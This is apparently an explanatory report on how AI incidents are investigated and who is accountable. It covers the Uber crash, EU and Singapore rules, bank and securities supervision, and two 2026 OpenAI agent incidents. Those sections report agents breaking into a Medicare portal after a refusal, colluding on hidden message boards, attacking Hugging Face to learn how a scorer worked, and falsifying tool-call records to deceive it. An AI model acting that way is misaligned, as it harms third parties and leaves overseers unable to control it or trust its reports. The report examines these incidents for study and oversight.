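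The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, hitting the pedestrian at 39 mph.

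A car travelling at 44 mph can stop in about 28 metres if it slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 44 mph it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so braking that hard more than 1.4 seconds before impact could have prevented the collision. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her, but at a little under 20 mph. This calculation ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force, but it shows that several corrections would have changed the outcome, including keeping the tracking history and removing the delay.

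The Board named a different probable cause: the operator failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against the complacency that develops when people supervise automation. It also cited Herzberg's impairment, her crossing away from a crosswalk, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

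These findings explain the operator's inattention as well as the software's behaviour. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed its video recordings of the operators. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as the last link in a long chain of decisions by the company. On that view, the order of the findings is debatable, because the Board could have named Uber's safety management as the probable cause without changing the timeline.

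Other institutions decided who was accountable. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US law bars the use of the Board's reports in civil claims for damages, which lets its investigators concentrate on preventing future crashes. The evidence behind a report can still reach a court by other routes.

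### Responsibility under EU law

EU law partly settles who is answerable before anyone knows which step failed. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company other than the original provider takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

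Suppose the lender bought a general-purpose office agent and configured it to assess loan applicants. If the result is a high-risk system, the lender becomes a provider as well as a deployer. It must then meet the requirements for providers on risk management, technical documentation and logging, even though it didn't build the model and can't inspect it.

Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to cooperate, supply the necessary information and give the new provider the technical access it can reasonably expect. This might help the lender arrange a replay. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and the lender could then have all the duties without much of the information it needs to meet them.

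Suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing with the provider on the information and access they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. An agent that relies on a free and open-source address-lookup tool may therefore include a component that nobody has a duty to explain. The EU has postponed Article 25's rules for high-risk systems along with the logging duties.

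Article 25 assigns regulatory duties, while the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

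The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the carpenter could not claim under it for his lapsed application. A family could claim if an agent meant to free up disk space permanently deleted their photographs and caused them a financial loss.

Claimants would have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, which requires evidence that the manufacturer holds. If they present enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with regard for confidentiality. The court can also require the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, so an unreadable log of 10,000 entries might not be enough.

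If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so a company could benefit from recording little. The directive partly prevents this by having the court also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. Its recitals extend this presumption to products that lack the logging the law requires.

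Another presumption applies if the family still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, particularly because the product is technically complex. They then have to show only that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely, and needn't explain how the model works. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example with replays in which the agent deletes the photographs whichever version of its software runs. The manufacturer therefore bears most of the difficulty created by an opaque sequence of decisions, although a judge still has to decide what counts as likely.

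The family also doesn't have to divide the blame. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and they can recover contributions from one another afterwards. Most arguments about the decisive step would then be between companies, which are better placed than the family to obtain the records.

All this depends on national law, because a directive doesn't itself impose duties on private companies. The deadline for national legislation is also 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its consumers would generally have to rely on existing law, based on a 1985 directive, until parliament acts. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Those claims might have covered some losses that the product rules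 leave out.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which concentrates instead on allocating responsibility before an agent starts work. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools it can reach, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the system's life, and give users the information they need to use agents responsibly.

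The guidance on accountability covers people inside the organisation, such as managers, product teams and security staff, and outside companies, such as model developers and tool providers. It recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and checking whether that oversight works. In the invoice example, a company that followed this advice would have assigned someone to approve the €5,000 threshold, so an investigator would know whom to ask about it.

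This could shorten an investigation considerably, but a list of assigned roles does not establish what caused a failure. It may also lead investigators to blame the person nearest to the final action. Uber had clearly assigned the Tempe operator to watch the road, a task that people are known to perform badly over long periods. The framework's warning about people trusting automation too readily applies to her case. An organisation should also have to show that the person it made responsible had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

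### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried the Medicare statistics portal and got in.

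| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
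| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government's account becomes public in Australia |

OpenAI had reviewed its records after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its email explained that the agent got in without a password by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

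*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay in notification and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company did not intend.

That describes the agent's task and OpenAI's intentions, but it doesn't explain why the agent responded to a refusal at one agency by breaking into another's website. An investigator would want to see the instructions, the reasoning and tool calls between the two attempts, and any earlier runs where the agent responded to a block the same way. She could then test whether a clearer instruction about permitted access would have prevented the break-in.

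OpenAI's public account was also less complete than its email. Novaknown, a small technology site, noted in *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) that OpenAI's published statement did not corroborate Albanese's claim that the agent had written files to the server. But OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file two weeks earlier. Anyone who read only the public statements would have thought the point was in dispute.

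OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was partial, which suggests that it had waited to find out more. He added that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

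The delay had at least two sources. OpenAI took about four weeks to send the email after documenting the incident, and the warning took another nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI could have contacted someone senior, and Services Australia could have escalated the email sooner. The agency was also responsible for a portal that accepted commands from strangers, but that doesn't excuse the agent for using this weakness or OpenAI for running the agent with internet access and reduced safeguards.

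Legal responsibility is less clear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't establish that no offence took place. Computer-crime laws commonly depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply to a company that learned of the intrusion two months later.

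On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The review recommended considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents and options for an offence of failing to prevent them. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that reporting was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to report. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties and commission independent evaluations.

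A reporting deadline would have addressed the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the two months before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents' runs. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public still lacks an independent account of the sequence of events.

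## Outside investigation of AI developers after the Hugging Face attack

Outside researchers examined OpenAI's records of another incident from the summer of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two research organisations sent three people to OpenAI's offices. They learned a lot about what the agents had done, but OpenAI's terms kept them from finding out why its models behaved that way.

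### The attack and the record of it

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it got in by retrieving a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened instead.

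On 8 July, some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the internal service they used to install software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents worked together to get a passing score anyway.

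On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

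Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts (execution traces that include the agents' raw reasoning), and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

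### What the agents were after

In July, the usual explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes a security researcher who compared them to a student breaking into the teacher's house for the answer key. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that grades the agents' work.

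The two explanations call for different remedies. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could keep answers out of their reach. That would have achieved little here, because within hours of setting up the message board the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything.

The agents held back from submitting the flag because they mistakenly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained it by the wrong route. They had concluded this from the paper that describes ExploitGym, but OpenAI had not included that check in its version, so an agent could have scored full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for a way to deceive the check. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked.

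The investigators also had an AI analyst label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most new agents arrived. Each agent could give several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
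| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

We can't tell from these counts which explanation is right, because with 97 agents in the first row and 89 in the second, at least 86 must have had both reasons. The analyst therefore chose a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another run's record for the solution it contained, or to see how the scorer had treated a solution.

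The sample is also weak because all 100 agents joined after others had found a way in, and the agents that started an attack may have had different aims from those that joined it. The search for credentials seems to have begun with an agent that was trying to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks, in case it contained useful information. That motive fits either explanation.

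All of this evidence is the agents' own account of their reasoning. Counterfactual replay would be a better test. An investigator could restart some of the agents from a point before the attack and tell half of them, truthfully, that nobody would check how they had obtained the flag. If the agents attacked mainly because of the scorer, most of that half should submit their flags without attacking Hugging Face. The investigators could not try this with the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

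The evidence against the answer-key explanation is fairly strong. A worked solution could still have helped an agent by showing it a permitted route to the flag, but many agents were already confident that their task had no such route. The evidence that most of them were targeting the scorer is weaker, because the 60% figure depends on labels that no person checked in detail, and it supports saying only that they seemed to be.

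### Altered transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agent had falsified the record of a tool call. The search missed several known cases, so the true share is probably higher. Every alteration the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents said in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people.

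A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these entries, because they were false from the start. An auditor would normally check what an agent says against the tool results, but an agent that can interfere with its tools can falsify both.

How much this matters depends on the finding. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack would hardly change if a few steps in 96 long transcripts were false, but a finding about what one agent did at one step could be completely wrong. If the lending agent could fake log entries, an entry recording its warning to the carpenter about the deadline would not be enough to establish that it sent one. The auditor would have to check the mail server's own records, which the agent couldn't reach.

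The message board was one such outside record. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more. The agents could also access the board, and some tried to delete or change messages, but the investigators found no case where this worked. Hugging Face's own server logs would be a stronger check on what the agents did on its systems.

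A search found no attempts by the agents to falsify their reasoning, which is odd because a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. In this incident, the reasoning may therefore be better evidence than some of the tool results.

The investigators also found no transcript that an agent had successfully edited after the fact, but they could not rule out such edits. Agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, a period the investigators did not examine.

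### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and their intrusion into more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. It left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

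The transcripts were also much less complete at first. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this set by taking 15 messages about the attack from the board and looking for their authors, and they found three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The final collection covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

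Without that test, the published account would have relied on less than a third of the record, and the company under investigation had selected that portion. Other auditors could easily copy the method, since it requires only a second record that the company did not use to select the first.

The investigators even had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. They estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested this by hiding a known time and trying to predict it, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could easily change the outcome of a dispute over which of two agents acted first.

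The AI analysts caused more serious problems. They produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst did not clearly describe this as deceptive in its write-up. In *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, published by The Indian Express, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous".

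GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. One safeguard would be to have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts and to examine where the two analyses differ. That would require OpenAI to let a competitor's model process its models' raw reasoning, which the company might well refuse to do unless a regulator insisted.

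The method had these faults, but three people could not have read all the material themselves in six days. The realistic alternative was to read a small sample by hand, which might have suited the question about motive. A person could have checked the labels on 30 of the 100 agents and reported how often the analyst was wrong.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI set the investigation's limits and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also decides whether the same researchers can return after the next incident, which gave them a reason to avoid offending it. The investigators also could not have analysed the transcripts without the free credits.

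Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew a critical report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. But they took no payment, and they stand by their substantive conclusions. They marked the redactions and declared that, apart from those, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their findings.

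That declaration helps readers judge how far to trust what remains, but it doesn't let them check the evidence. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others.

The reply answers the suspicion that OpenAI shaped the findings reasonably well, but it answers the objection to the scope much less well. An accurate account of one week can still mislead readers about a problem that began two months earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, decides for itself what to investigate after a crash and can compel companies to hand over evidence.

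Limited access was still much better than none. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which he complains mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. OpenAI also deserves some credit for supplying the additional transcripts, since they showed how little of the record its first selection had covered.

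### The access a root-cause investigation needs

METR had described a more thorough kind of investigation in late July. It wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a May report on agents from several developers.

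According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. It says they would need four kinds of access, and that the investigators at OpenAI had only part of this access.

| Access | What it could establish | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what prevents it | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
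| Complete transcripts or environments | What happened, and in what order | Most transcripts from one week |
| Interviews with staff | How the company trained and supervised the agents | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training | None, because the question was out of scope |

METR would also like developers to retrain a model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the training equivalent of counterfactual replay, and it could be extremely expensive for a large model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower inquiries to supply basic facts sooner.

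### What the law lets an outsider demand

EU law comes closest to METR's list. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This access would allow reruns if the model still exists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and fine a provider that refuses access. Article 91 allows it to demand documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. That could include transcripts, although the article does not mention them.

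These powers might not have covered the main model in the attack. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI described the main model as a research model it did not intend to release. The Commission would have had a stronger claim to examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. If it had run only that model, it would have learned about a small minority of the attackers.

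In the United States, the main legal duties so far concern reporting. After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. That is broadly true at the federal level, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an attack that exposed private data and credentials without hurting anyone might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

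Reporting an incident promptly would help the victim and might lead a regulator to ask questions. But the report would contain the developer's own account, written before anyone could have analysed 1,300 transcripts. In July, such a report might well have repeated the answer-key explanation. To correct it later, someone outside the company would need the records and the power to examine them.

Annual audits under Illinois' SB 315 are due to start in 2028. They could check whether a developer keeps its agents' transcripts and preserves the models involved in an incident. But they would be a slow way to find out why an attack happened, because the auditor might arrive ten months later and have to rely on whatever the company had kept. The findings would also depend heavily on whether the auditor could choose the transcripts and rerun the models, or had to work from the developer's summaries.

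Two California bills from 2025 address who should do the auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve independent bodies to certify AI developers' models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Either could make it easier to find a competent auditor with no stake in the result. Neither competence nor independence would by itself have given the investigators at OpenAI the missing model.

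Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls and external auditors. An auditor could not enforce the accord in court if a company refused to give her a transcript.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators could examine the systems before an incident and would already know where to find the records if one occurred. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them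 on site.

In some respects the evaluators had deeper access than the Hugging Face investigators, but they could tell the public less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. The terms of those evaluations should at least let evaluators say whether a redaction affected their conclusions, as the Hugging Face investigators could. They should also require the developer to keep every model involved in a serious incident in a form investigators can run. OpenAI encrypted its research model for understandable security reasons, but until someone outside the company can run it under supervision, the explanation of the attack will depend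 mostly on what the agents wrote.

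## Banking and securities supervision

Bank examiners have much of the power that the investigators at OpenAI lacked. In the United States, federal examiners can inspect a bank's records, question its staff and order it to change unsafe practices. They also have long experience of reviewing banks' statistical models, but reviewing an agent's actions is closer to what securities regulators do when they reconstruct a series of orders.

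### How a bank validates a model

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a transfer is fraudulent, based on details such as the amount, the payee and the customer's usual spending. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that divided the validation of such a model into three parts.

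The validator examines the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense for its purpose. She might ask whether the developers trained it on transfers from new accounts as well as old ones. In outcomes analysis, she compares the model's estimates with what happened. If 1,000 transfers each scored about 0.05, around 50 should have been fraudulent. If 90 were, the model is underestimating the risk, because chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. In ongoing monitoring, the bank repeats such checks to see whether the model still works as customers and criminals change their habits.

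According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, the 2011 guidance also called for a review of each model at least once a year and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their criticism. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, with one component each for input, processing and reporting the result.

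An agent that handles the bank's fraud alerts does not fit that definition well. It might read the customer's history, text her, wait for an answer and release the money. Its output is a series of actions, and a validator has no true value to compare a text message with. The agent also shapes its own input, since the customer is replying to its message.

Testing an agent on past cases is also harder. The bank can test a new fraud score on last year's transfers because it already knows which ones were fraudulent. Testing an agent may require answers to questions that nobody asked at the time, and, as with counterfactual replay, the bank's records don't contain them.

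### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, as announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but drops the annual review. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It defines a model more narrowly, as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce a quantitative estimate. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing.

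The agencies' guidance therefore covers the score that raises a fraud alert at the bank, but not the agent that decides what to do about the alert. It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so a program that released every held transfer below $500 would be outside its scope, even though it would move customers' money.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC announced that non-compliance would bring no supervisory criticism. The FDIC wrote in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that non-compliance "alone" would not bring criticism. A footnote in the guidance, which Sullivan & Cromwell quote, supports the FDIC's version because it allows regulators to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore criticise a bank for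 skipping a validation step only if there is a further problem, such as customers' money being left exposed as a result.

Banks' general duties still apply to agents. The guidance recommends that a bank use its broader risk-management practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. It acknowledges that the 2011 guidance suited language models poorly, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without replacing it. It adds that the old system, which assigned each model an owner and an independent validator, stops working when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

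Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, has asked the regulators to withdraw other recent changes that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. If those changes stay, examiners using their general powers may have to show more before they can object to a weakly controlled agent.

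In April, the agencies also promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not seem to have issued it by the end of November 2026. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned, and a law firm's mid-November survey of the regulatory background did not mention it.

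The FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. The agency asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a technology from properly controlled experiments, and how they should assess a bank's response to AI threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The answers may be useful for AI agents, but they won't settle how a bank should validate one.

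### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title comes from an executive order's term for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The framework concentrates on generative and agentic systems, and its sixteen components cover matters such as permitted use, human oversight, testing and documentation.

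The OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do, whatever the technology. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The April guidance would cover neither.

The purpose component is the most useful one for an auditor. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may set out in testable terms what an agent can do alone and when it has to stop and ask. If the agent then acts outside that purpose, examiners may treat this as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the bank approved its fraud agent only to collect evidence, and the agent releases a hold on a genuine transfer. The customer is happy and the bank has lost nothing, so a validator who looked only at outcomes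 would count the run as a success, but the examiner could still record a failure.

The framework also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if a new prompt or a vendor's update changes its behaviour, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports. The framework has four risk tiers, based on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how far the system acts alone. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or money. An agent that releases fraud holds would probably belong in Tier 1.

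The framework also covers systems that stay online while doing the wrong thing. Banks have good alarms for outages, but an agent that releases the wrong transfers may work quickly and report no errors. The framework therefore points examiners to limits on how fast an agent can act, ways to shut it down, and procedures for compensating customers.

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a law-firm article, says the framework's considerations include keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. A second law-firm article, National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, advises banks to preserve inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. That list is close to the record an auditor needs, but no regulator requires it.

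The whole framework is similarly permissive. It creates no new expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its effect will come through examiners' questions, which began before it appeared. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from October, reports that the three federal regulators were asking whether banks could clearly track and audit their agents' decisions. A bank would struggle to answer yes without a decent execution trace, so the question may improve record-keeping more than the framework's text does.

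State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own framework in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada has taken the opposite approach to scope. Its federal regulator of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and requires only that a model process data to generate "results", which need not be quantitative estimates. A language-model agent would therefore probably count as a model in Canada, or at least contain one.

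Under the guideline, an institution assessing a model's risk must consider how far it can explain the model's results. A more autonomous model may receive a higher risk rating, which brings closer review and monitoring. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. That is somewhat stronger than the guideline, which lets institutions judge how much explanation each use requires.

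An advantage of the Canadian approach is that every agent should have an owner, an inventory entry and a review before deployment. But the guideline does not specify what an explanation of a series of actions should contain. A bank could explain its fraud agent's decisions one at a time, as if each were a separate prediction, and reasonably believe it had complied.

### Supervising what an agent does

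Securities regulators supervise conduct as well as models. A brokerage must supervise the people who act for it and keep records of their business. Regulators can apply the same duties to an AI agent without first deciding whether it is a model.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, released its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. *Proof of Execution* notes that the report was the first to set out considerations for supervising and testing agents that carry out multi-step tasks. FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain, and so hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, how to monitor its access to systems and data, and where to involve a person. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording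 which model version was used.

These suggestions add no new rules, and FINRA does not define an adequate trace. A firm that kept only prompts and final outputs, and not the tool results in between, could claim to have followed the advice on logs.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate most of the world's securities markets, published a toolkit for supervisors in 2026. A summary on Mondaq explains that supervisors may assess risk from the nature of the AI system, the level of human oversight, and the possible harm to clients and markets. On oversight, they would ask whether a person would detect a fault and be able to fix it before it caused harm. The toolkit distinguishes four arrangements:

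| Arrangement | When the system acts |
|---|---|
| Human in control | Never on its own; a person decides whether to use its output |
| Human in the loop | Only if a person approves |
| Human on the loop | Unless a person objects |
| Human out of the loop | Without human involvement |

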